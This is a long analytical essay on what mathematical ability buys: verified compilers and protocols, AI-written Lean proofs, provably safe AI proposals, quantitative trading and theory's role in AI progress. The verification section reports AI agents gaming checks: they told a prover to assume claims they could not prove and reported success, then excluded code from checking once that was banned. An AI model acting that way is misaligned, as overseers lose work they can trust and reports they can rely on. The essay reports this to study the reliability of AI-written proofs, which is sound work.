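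One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its optimization steps preserve a program's meaning. Six bugs in its front end, which the proof did not cover, made it produce wrong code. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted one instruction's 16-bit limit on a number, and CompCert tried to use −44,432. The next program in the chain caught the error. Six processor-years of testing found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, although Yang and colleagues had found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested.

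*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of data consistent across several computers.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | a Verdi server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
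| Verification tools | 3 | with incompatible libraries installed, IronFleet's tool accepted incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, because Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for them and they are common in mature unverified systems. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern matches CompCert's and helps testers decide where to look. The connecting code, specifications and tools at fault typically came to only a few hundred lines, and a testing kit aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

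### Spectre and the Wi-Fi attack

Sometimes the false assumption concerns the hardware. In January 2018 Paul Kocher and other researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that works on most modern processors. Suppose a program checks that a number i is below 16, reads entry i of a 16-entry list, and uses the value to choose a slot in a second table. Under the programming language's rules, the program never reads past the end of the list, and an engineer could prove this.

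To save time, though, the processor guesses the outcome of the check and carries on. An attacker supplies valid numbers until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then supplies one that points to a secret elsewhere in memory. The processor reads the secret, say 83, and fetches slot 83 before the check shows that the guess was wrong. It cancels the result, but slot 83 stays in the cache, a small fast memory. The attacker times a read from each slot, finds that slot 83 is the quickest to read, and learns the secret.

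The proof fails to protect the secret because the definition of the language mentions neither caches nor guesses. Researchers have since built mathematical models of processors that include both. But manufacturers leave many details of their chips unpublished, so researchers often have to measure how a chip behaves before they can prove anything about it.

WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, has a handshake, in which a device and a router agree on a key, and an encryption method that uses the key. Cryptographers published a security proof for each. In 2017, more than a decade later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that worked on the two in combination and needed no fault in the hardware.

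The encryption method uses the key and a counter to produce a stream of bits, then combines the stream with the message by XOR. The same counter value must never occur twice with the same key. A device installs the key and resets the counter when it receives the third of four handshake messages, which comes from the router. If an attacker blocks the device's reply, the router sends its message again, and the device reinstalls the same key and resets the counter. Two messages then use the same stream. Suppose the attacker knows that one message was 1010 and sees it transmitted as 1100. Combining the two by XOR gives the stream, 0110. If the second transmission is 0011, XOR with 0110 reveals the message 0101.

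Both proofs were still correct after the attack. The handshake's proof shows that an attacker can't learn the key, and in this attack the attacker never does. The other proof shows that the encryption method is secure as long as no counter value repeats. Nobody had proved that a device installs each key only once. In 2018, the discoverers of the attack found gaps in their own first countermeasures. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first mathematical model detailed enough to reveal the attack, and proved that the patched protocol meets its security goals. The model covers the handshake, the encryption and features such as sleep mode together. The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding the standard.

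### What cheap proof changes

AI provers remove most of the work in projects like seL4. If the proof had taken no work, the kernel would have required about a ninth of the total effort, and the share spent writing the top-level specification would have grown from under 2% to about 13%. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), expects specification to become "the core engineering discipline". As a shortcut for some programs, he recommends writing a slow version that is obviously correct, then having an AI system write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same results.

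His main example is zlib, a widely used compression library, which AI agents rewrote in Lean. They proved that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That guarantee is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller, or readable by other software. The agents also ran zlib's existing tests, which the new version passed.

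kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break this software. A Claude agent ran it more than 105 million times on varied inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a serious one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and the program can write far beyond them. A zip file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger the error. The agent also crashed the part that reads zip archives, about which nobody had proved anything.

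Relying on a formal proof also assumes that the proof checker is correct. According to release notes from Lean (2026), one of that year's kernel bugs, fixed in July, allowed a malicious program to get a proof of any statement accepted.

A larger project shows how specifications fail when AI writes them. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write about 76,000 lines of security software. Automatic provers confirmed nearly all of the 49,280 facts needed to verify this software and one small human-written component, and agents proved the rest in an interactive prover. Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human effort than verification by hand, based on one comparison: a junior developer needed six weeks for an encryption scheme that took about six hours of supervision with agents. For most of the software, the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors but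 don't show that it computes the right thing.

Several faults got through. One routine packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme. In software for secure remote login, an agent put two ingredients of a key in the wrong order. Every proof passed and the connection seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, a standard implementation. The agents also cheated by telling the prover to assume claims they could not prove, then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, agents excluded pieces of code from checking instead.

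*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects in the 90 minutes allowed for each. Stronger AI models have come out since. In five cases, agents replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The replacements met the specifications, which did not mention speed.

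Provers can also help find errors in specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could meet a given specification, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. This method catches impossible specifications, but not ones that can be met but are still wrong, such as one that puts the ingredients of a key in the wrong order. Independent reviewers can catch some of those. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers, and reviewers who produced concrete counterexamples found specification errors that the agents' own tests had missed.

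### Proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers want safety proofs for AI systems themselves. In "Provably Safe Systems" (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called such proofs the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their examples include DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably stops working outside a permitted place or period.

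*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general scheme with three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical model of the AI system and its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model. In the heater example, the world model contains the heating rate and the thermometer's error, the specification is "below 100", and Lean is the verifier. The world model need not be complete, and it can be built to overestimate danger. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm never happens.

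Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified the onboard software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but that proved nothing about the landing. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

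Dickson argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of activity in one very simple cell. Researchers also lack the data they would need to start such a simulation. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. A buyer who receives a proof about a machine also has no easy way to confirm that the machine they have is the one the proof describes.

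One reply is that Dickson's objection applies to a harder task than the one proposed. A synthesizer that refuses to make listed pathogens needs no simulation of the body, although the guarantee then covers only the pathogens on the list. In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answers that engineers could design new systems to be easy to verify, so they would not have to verify arbitrary ones. He says his focus is on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, and he expects cheap AI-written proofs to make this practical.

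Another participant accepts that engineers could prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but doubts that they could prove it harmless to everything else. An ordinary-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server, and proving that this cannot happen would require a description of every such server. A third participant points out that an AI system could act outside the protected infrastructure.

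The disagreement is mostly about which properties people can write down. Lean-style proof has advanced a great deal since Dickson's essay appeared, but that improves only the verifier. Dickson already thought AI was likely to help there, and argued that the obstacles were in the world model, the specification and the data, where superhuman mathematics adds much less. Guarantees about a chip or a login system look achievable, except against faults like Spectre, but a guarantee that an AI system will never harm anyone does not, because nobody can state it precisely. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker takes a similar position, supporting the use of AI to build verified software but denying that this can replace other work on AI safety.

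### What defenders gain

Verified infrastructure would still help defenders a great deal. An attacker needs only one mistake in a program, and AI systems now find mistakes cheaply. A proof can rule out a whole class of mistakes, such as buffer overflows, for every possible input, which testing can never do. Most of the unexpected breaks in Fluri and colleagues' tests exploited programming errors, and a proof of this kind could have prevented many of them.

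Companies already use such proofs. Lean (2026) describes SampCert, which generates the random noise that an Amazon service adds to statistics to protect people's privacy. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof and runs over twice as fast as a standard alternative on one common task, so verified software need not be slow. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in the programming language Rust and verifying the code as engineers write it. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and have two AI provers complete the proofs.

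De Moura wants verified components to be free for anyone to use, so this leverage would give nobody an exclusive advantage. It would also reduce the advantage an agency gets from hoarding software bugs. But a system is protected only once its owner installs the verified version, and until then the old code is exposed to attackers who have the same AI tools.

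## Estimating how much money mathematical skill can earn

Mathematics can also bring power indirectly, by earning money. Financial markets are a natural place to try, because a trader can use a new method as soon as it works.

### Renaissance Technologies

The strongest case is Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm that Jim Simons started in 1978. Simons had broken codes for the US government, won a leading prize in geometry and chaired the mathematics department at Stony Brook University. He recruited Leonard Baum, a fellow codebreaker, and then the number theorist James Ax. In 1989 Elwyn Berlekamp, an expert on error-correcting codes, rebuilt the trading system with several colleagues. Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who later ran the firm, came from IBM's speech recognition group in 1993.

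The firm's Medallion fund began trading in 1988. Through 2018 it earned an average of 66% a year before fees and never had a losing year by that measure, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. After fees, the average was about 39%. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* puts the total trading profit at $100 billion, most of it for employees. The firm says very little, so these figures come from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman.

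Baum had helped develop an algorithm for inferring hidden states from noisy observations. For example, a market might switch between calm and volatile states that nobody can see directly, and each state makes certain price changes more likely. The algorithm starts with a guess about the states, calculates how probable each state was on each day, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats. IBM's researchers used the same technique to infer words from sounds. The technique is clever statistics, but it doesn't require a deep theorem, and the geometry that made Simons famous has no known role in the fund.

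The rest was mostly careful work. Renaissance collected detailed price records before most traders did, and corrected the errors in them, since a mistyped price can look like a pattern. Its staff also studied how to trade without moving prices against themselves.

The predictions only had to be slightly better than chance. Mercer reportedly told a friend that the firm was right on 50.75% of its trades. Suppose a stock moves up or down 2% each day and a trader predicts the direction correctly 52.5% of the time. The trader's average gain, or edge, is 0.1% per trade. Over 10,000 independent trades of equal size, the chance of an overall loss is about one in 3.5 million.

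Such steady gains let a fund borrow heavily. If its positions earn 6.6% a year and it holds $10 of positions for each dollar of its own, it earns 66% on its own money before interest. A 2014 US Senate inquiry described bank contracts that let hedge funds, including Medallion, hold as much as $20 of positions for each dollar of their own.

### Why the fund stopped growing

Medallion had $3.3 billion in about 2000, according to TurtleTrader's *Jim Simons*, and the firm later capped it near $10 billion. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, which summarizes an analysis by the finance professor Bradford Cornell, notes that large yearly payouts appear to keep the fund's size constant. On paper, $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by 2018. At that rate, $1 million would have grown to about $4 trillion, which no market could have supplied.

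The reason is price impact. A trader who buys a stock uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up. On average, the rise follows a square-root law:

price rise = Y × σ × √(Q/V),

where Q is the value of the order, V the value of the stock traded each day, σ its typical daily move and Y a constant near 1. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) confirmed the law in a complete survey of the Tokyo exchange. Patience doesn't avoid the cost, because *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that the rise does not depend on how long the trader takes to complete the order.

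For a stock that trades $1 billion a day and typically moves 2%, a trader with an edge of 0.1% makes a profit of

Q × (0.1% − 2% × √(Q/$1 billion)),

taking Y as 1. An order of $2.5 million moves the price by the full 0.1% and earns nothing. The best order is about $1.1 million. Price impact takes two thirds of the edge and leaves a profit of about $370. If the edge doubles, the best order is four times as large and each dollar earns twice as much, so the profit rises eightfold. The last column of the table assumes one such trade a day in each of 500 stocks, for 250 days.

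| Edge | 2% moves predicted correctly | Best order | Profit per trade | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52.5% | $1.1 million | $370 | $46 million |
| 0.2% | 55% | $4.4 million | $3,000 | $370 million |
| 0.4% | 60% | $18 million | $24,000 | $3 billion |
| 0.8% | 70% | $71 million | $190,000 | $24 billion |

These estimates are rough. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) gives Y as about 0.5 for US stocks, which would make each profit four times as large. But the trader also has to sell, and if selling costs as much as buying, the profits fall back to the table's figures. All four orders are between 0.1% and 10% of the day's trading, the range in which *Co-impact* (2018) found that the law holds relatively well.

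A much better predictor could therefore earn far more than its rivals before the size of the market limited its profits. It is less clear that anyone can predict 70% of daily moves, because prices respond to news, and nobody can deduce future news from a theorem. Better mathematics would only help traders extract more from the data they already have.

Renaissance's funds for outside investors show how managing more money can lower returns, even for a firm with the same talent. These funds hold positions for longer, so they can absorb tens of billions of dollars, but they make fewer independent bets. In the earlier example, making 400 trades instead of 10,000 would raise the chance of a loss to about one in six. The gap in returns was modest in 2016, when two of the outside funds gained 21.5% and 10.7% and Medallion gained 25%, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020).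 In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while three outside funds had lost between 20% and 27% by October. Renaissance told clients that its trading programs had overcompensated for the crash in March.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had even more celebrated theorists. Its partners included Myron Scholes, who co-developed the Black–Scholes formula, and Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics with him. The fund earned about 40% a year after fees in 1995 and 1996.

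Many of LTCM's trades were bets that two similar prices would converge. A new 30-year US government bond and one issued six months earlier make almost the same payments, but investors often pay slightly more for the new one because it is easier to sell. LTCM bought the older bond, borrowed the new one and sold it, and waited for the price gap to close. The profit on each pair was tiny, so the fund held about $25 of assets for each dollar of its own, and a 4% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped it out.

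In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, frightened investors rushed into whatever was easiest to sell, and the price gaps LTCM had bet would narrow widened instead. LTCM had calculated that its typical daily gain or loss was about $45 million, but on August 21 it lost about $550 million. If its results had followed the bell curve, a day like that would not have been expected even once in the age of the universe. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks and securities firms, which put in about $3.6 billion and took control of the fund.

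The mathematical model had left out other traders. Many firms had copied LTCM's positions, and they all needed to sell at once. When funds have borrowed heavily, a fall in prices forces them to sell more. If a fund has $5 billion of capital and $125 billion of assets, a 2% fall in the assets leaves it with $2.5 billion of capital. It must then sell about $60 billion of assets to return to its original ratio of assets to capital, which pushes prices down further.

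A proof checker would not have caught the omission, because LTCM needed to know what its rivals held, and they kept that secret. Renaissance had a milder version of the problem in August 2007, when its main fund for outside investors lost 8.7%. Simons said that other hedge funds had been forced to sell, which upset the relationships between stocks that his programs relied on.

### The largest trading firms in 2026

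The firms that now earn the most from quantitative trading are market makers, which offer to buy and sell all day and earn the small difference between the two prices. Jane Street, with 3,500 employees, made $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, 11% more than JPMorgan, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Citadel Securities made about $12.2 billion, according to Sen at Reuters, and Hudson River Trading made $12.3 billion, according to the trade publication Hedgeweek. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Hudson River made $11.4 billion, according to Eastmoney's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026).

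Revenue is a poor measure of mathematical skill. Jane Street's total includes gains on its stakes in private companies, and market makers' revenue also depends on capital, fast connections and a steady flow of customers. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the firm lost about that much in July 2026, partly through its stake in Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund. Jane Street had bought options that pay off in a sharp fall, but AI stocks fell gradually, so the options protected it less than usual, according to Hedgeweek. But a partner wrote that the firm's short-term trading, where prediction matters most, seemed more profitable than ever. The firm had still made more than $40 billion by mid-August.

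These firms are spending heavily on AI. Jane Street has committed about $6 billion to rent computing from CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. XTX Markets, a London firm with just over 250 employees, has more than 25,000 graphics processors, according to Renaissance Philanthropy, a charity separate from the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies. XTX made a profit of £1.71 billion in 2025 (Chmiel, 2026, *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*).

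XTX also funds mathematics. XTX Markets lists £26 million for pure mathematics at British universities and a $2.2 million prize for AI systems that solve olympiad problems, and in April XTX Markets (2026) pledged $40 million for scholarships for young mathematicians and scientists. These gifts are philanthropy, so they are weak evidence of what the firm expects theorems to earn. Its spending on computers, including a planned data center in Finland that will cost over €1 billion, is better evidence of what it thinks improves its forecasts.

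### AI systems as traders

AI traders have done poorly in public tests. In the Alpha Arena contest of late 2025, six AI models started with $10,000 each. Four lost money, including GPT-5, which finished with $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

A few accounts over a few weeks could be bad luck, but larger groups have done no better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,505 AI agents that traded volatile cryptocurrencies with their users' money for three weeks. Only 16% of the accounts made a profit, though a 2.3% fee on every trade made profits difficult. In a later group, which traded mostly with pretend money, the agents made a profit on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for ordinary retail traders. They typically held positions worth five times the money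 they staked, whether the market was calm or volatile. When Barton and colleagues gave 416 of the recorded situations to several leading AI models, they found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

Tests on past data can make an AI trader look much better than it is. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a stock on good company news and bets against it on bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date. But many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, and when Wang let the rule trade only after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade. AI models may also remember how stocks moved. Given no data, one model correctly guessed 75% of the time whether stocks rose or fell over periods in 2022.

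After correcting for such leaks, Wang ran six small and mid-sized AI models 91 times. No run showed significant skill at choosing stocks. In the median run, general market movements and investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. The models earned just as much without the news.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent exception, a practice account that gained 34.5% between March and August 2026 while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its gain isn't evidence that the AI analysts could pick stocks. Its largest decline was also bigger than the fund's.

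All of this is weak evidence about a superhuman system, because most of the tests used cheap AI models with public data, and anyone who owned a profitable AI trader would have good reason to keep quiet. The results do show that general reasoning ability alone has not been enough to beat the market.

### From money to power

A trading method loses value when rivals find it. *Co-impact* reports that traders who buy the same stock on the same day share a combined price impact. Suppose three rivals discover the 0.1% edge and each also orders $1.1 million. The combined order is four times as large, so it moves the price twice as far, and each trader loses $370 instead of earning $370. If all four cut their orders to the most profitable size, each earns only about $55. A trading secret can therefore lose most of its value faster than a secret attack on a cipher, which still works when a rival has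 it too.

Renaissance makes its researchers sign agreements not to work for competitors or disclose its methods. In 2003 it sued Millennium, a rival that had hired two of its researchers. The two reportedly earned Millennium $100 million before it agreed to dismiss them and pay Renaissance $20 million.

Governments can also take the money or stop the trading. In July 2025 India's securities regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating a stock index, which the firm denied, and barred it from the market until it deposited about $570 million. In 2021 Renaissance executives agreed to pay up to $7 billion in taxes and penalties over the bank contracts that had financed Medallion.

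Trading can earn sums that are large for a firm but modest for a state. Hedgeweek reports that in 2025 specialist trading firms made $114 billion in trading revenue and banks made $260.7 billion. A firm that captured all of it would have made about $375 billion, roughly 5% of what the US federal government spends in a year. The Medallion fund's profits over three decades would pay for about five days of that spending. A superior predictor could also win money from ordinary investors, so $375 billion is a rough guide to scale, not a strict limit.

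What money achieves depends on the people and institutions that accept it. In the 2016 US election campaign, Simons gave about $26 million, nearly all to liberal causes, and his colleague Mercer gave about $25 million to conservative ones. Both had made their fortunes at the same fund, and their donations largely offset each other. Simons had more lasting influence through a foundation that supports mathematics and science and has its own research institute, but it took more than 20 years and a large staff to build. An AI system with a profitable strategy would need people from the start to open its account, lend to it and carry out whatever it pays for, and a bank or a court could freeze the account.

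## Estimating what mathematics would add to AI research

A more capable AI system is better at chemistry, codebreaking and trading alike, so if theorems could speed up AI development, an advantage in mathematics would spread to other fields.

Most AI systems are neural networks. During training, a program shows the network examples, measures its error (the loss), and adjusts each of the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. All of this is arithmetic, so mathematics can describe the procedure as exactly as it describes a cipher. But the outcome also depends on the training data, which includes text from the internet that no known equation describes.

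### Theory that came after practice

Classical learning theory gives guarantees about how well a system will do on new examples if the system is too limited to fit arbitrary data. In "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard networks meet that condition. They trained the networks on 50,000 photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned essentially all the labels, which they could only have memorized. When trained on the true labels, the same networks classified most new photographs correctly. But because they could also fit random labels, the classical theory guaranteed only that their error rate would be at most 100%, which is true of any system.

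Explanations of particular techniques have also failed. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network and let one image network train in a fourteenth as many steps. They thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs from shifting as earlier layers changed. In 2018, after engineers had been using the technique for three years, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise after the rescaling so that the inputs shifted more than in an ordinary network, and training was still nearly as fast. They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly.

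Adam, a rule for updating a model's parameters during training, had a faulty convergence proof. In 2018, Sashank Reddi and colleagues found the error and gave a simple problem on which Adam fails. Lean would have rejected the proof, but Adam became the standard choice for training language models despite the error.

Researchers found scaling laws, which predict how the loss falls as networks grow, by measurement. A widely used one is

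L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times as much computing to make the network about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later DeepMind's researchers found that both should grow about 3.2 times. Their network, Chinchilla, beat one four times its size that had used a similar amount of computing. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to experiments on networks that were too small, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. More measurement corrected it.

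In December 2017 Ali Rahimi told machine learning's main conference that the field had become "alchemy". He described a team whose error rate jumped from under 25% to over 99% because somebody had changed how a software library rounded numbers. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that the telescope and the steam engine came before the theories that explained them, and that a preference for methods with tidy theory had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than a decade. Progress since then supports LeCun's view of how to advance quickly, but it doesn't resolve Rahimi's complaint that engineers could not explain failures in systems people were starting to rely on.

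### Where theory helped

Diffusion models, which generate images, are the best-known case. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took the idea from the physics of gases in 2015. The method adds noise to pictures in small steps and trains a network to remove it. For example, adding 0.8 times a pixel value of 0.5 to 0.6 times a noise value of 1.0 gives 1.0. A network that predicts the noise correctly can recover the pixel as (1.0 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

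Diffusion models needed a good deal of probability theory, most of it already available, but experiments changed how they were trained. In "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" (2020), researchers at Berkeley ignored the weights that the theory gave to different noise levels, and a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures fell from 13.5 to 3.2. Later that year Jiaming Song and colleagues used mathematics to derive a shortcut that produced pictures 10 to 50 times faster from the same trained network.

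The technique muP needed the most new theory. A developer has to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the best rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. This is because each unit adds up signals from n units in the layer before. The optimizer Adam moves every parameter by about the same amount, and these moves tend to push the sum in one direction, so doubling n doubles their effect. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to compensate, which for most layers means dividing the learning rate by n. They tuned a network with 40 million parameters and used the same settings, adjusted by their rules, for one with 6.7 billion. The larger network beat the published GPT-3 network of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the main training run. Trying 20 learning rates at full size would have taken 20 such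 runs.

Keller Jordan and collaborators released Muon, a rival to Adam, in 2024. An update to a layer is a table of numbers that combines many directions of change, and a few strong directions usually dominate. Muon evens them out by replacing each direction's strength s with

3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

and repeating this five times. Strengths of 0.1 and 1 both end up near 0.7. The underlying algebra is decades old, and Jordan's team found the three constants by numerical search. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed only about 52% of the computing that Adam's usual version did. But Kaiyue Wen and colleagues then tuned the older method more carefully and found that the advantage of optimizers like Muon shrank from 1.4 times on small networks to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Noah Amsel and colleagues have since proved which polynomials are best for this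 job. Using them improved a small language model slightly.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, needed careful accounting more than deep theory. A language model compares every word in a text with every other, so 16,000 words produce a table of 256 million scores. Older programs wrote the table to the graphics chip's slow main memory and read it back. Each output is a weighted average, so FlashAttention can compute it from running totals, one block at a time in fast memory, without storing the table. The answer is the same apart from rounding. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with a widely used program, and BERT, a model whose code specialists had already tuned, trained 15% faster than the record. Dao and colleagues also proved a limit on how far anyone could reduce the memory traffic, but the speedup didn't depend on that proof. Google's AlphaEvolve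 later found faster training kernels by timing candidates.

### Dividing the credit

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used results from 231 language models to estimate how quickly training methods improved. It estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, this made training about 22,000 times more efficient, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew about a million times. A separate calculation attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to greater scale and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

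Gundlach and colleagues then tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern features from small networks one by one and measured how much more computing each removal required. Most features reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, which processes all the words at once. This gain grew with scale, from about 8 times at one performance level to 29 times at a higher one. When extended to the amounts of computing used in 2023, the measurements account for a total gain of about 3,360 times.

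| Change | Gain | Share of total (log scale) | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% | experiments on translation |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7 times | 16% | curves fitted to over 400 training runs |
| Smaller changes together | 2.6 times | 12% | mostly trial and error, some theory |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters.

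A generous estimate would credit mathematics with all of the smaller changes, or 12% of the algorithmic gain. On the same log scale, algorithms supplied about 42% of the combined growth in computing and efficiency that Ho and colleagues found, so mathematics would get about 5% of the whole. Counting Chinchilla's curve fitting as mathematics raises this share to about 12%. These figures leave out FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the number of operations, and the trial runs that muP avoids. They also measure only what human theorists achieved, and a superhuman prover could achieve more.

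Newer studies attribute more of the progress to data and computing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small networks using each combination of published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing, and better methods as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The data improved mainly because developers collected more of it and trained filters to pick the useful pages. Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large networks, and that many changes in method were valuable because they made it possible to train large networks. Their biggest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, while the largest commercial runs have probably passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of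 the improvement at the frontier to computing, which rose nearly 5,000-fold among the top models in its data.

Progress may have sped up since. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that the loss fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once and added more computing. Cotra and Denain don't mention a theorem, and neither does gw. Pretraining loss also doesn't capture improvements from later stages of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of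 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

### Patel's argument and Erdil's slower forecast

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's success in mathematics shows what will soon happen to AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. But he does not expect theorems to drive this progress. He writes that deep learning has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory, and that AI companies care only whether a new recipe works.

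Provers succeed by trying enormous numbers of approaches and connecting ideas from different fields, but they have shown little ability to ask important new questions. Patel thinks that weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because a company can profit from thousands of small improvements that nobody understands. His example is the Transformer. Researchers already knew its main ingredient, attention, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that somebody could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

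Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as it had been a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that METR acknowledged substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. Another critic, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work lies in choosing a measure that AI can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that the loss on unseen text is already such a measure. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows that this measure is incomplete.

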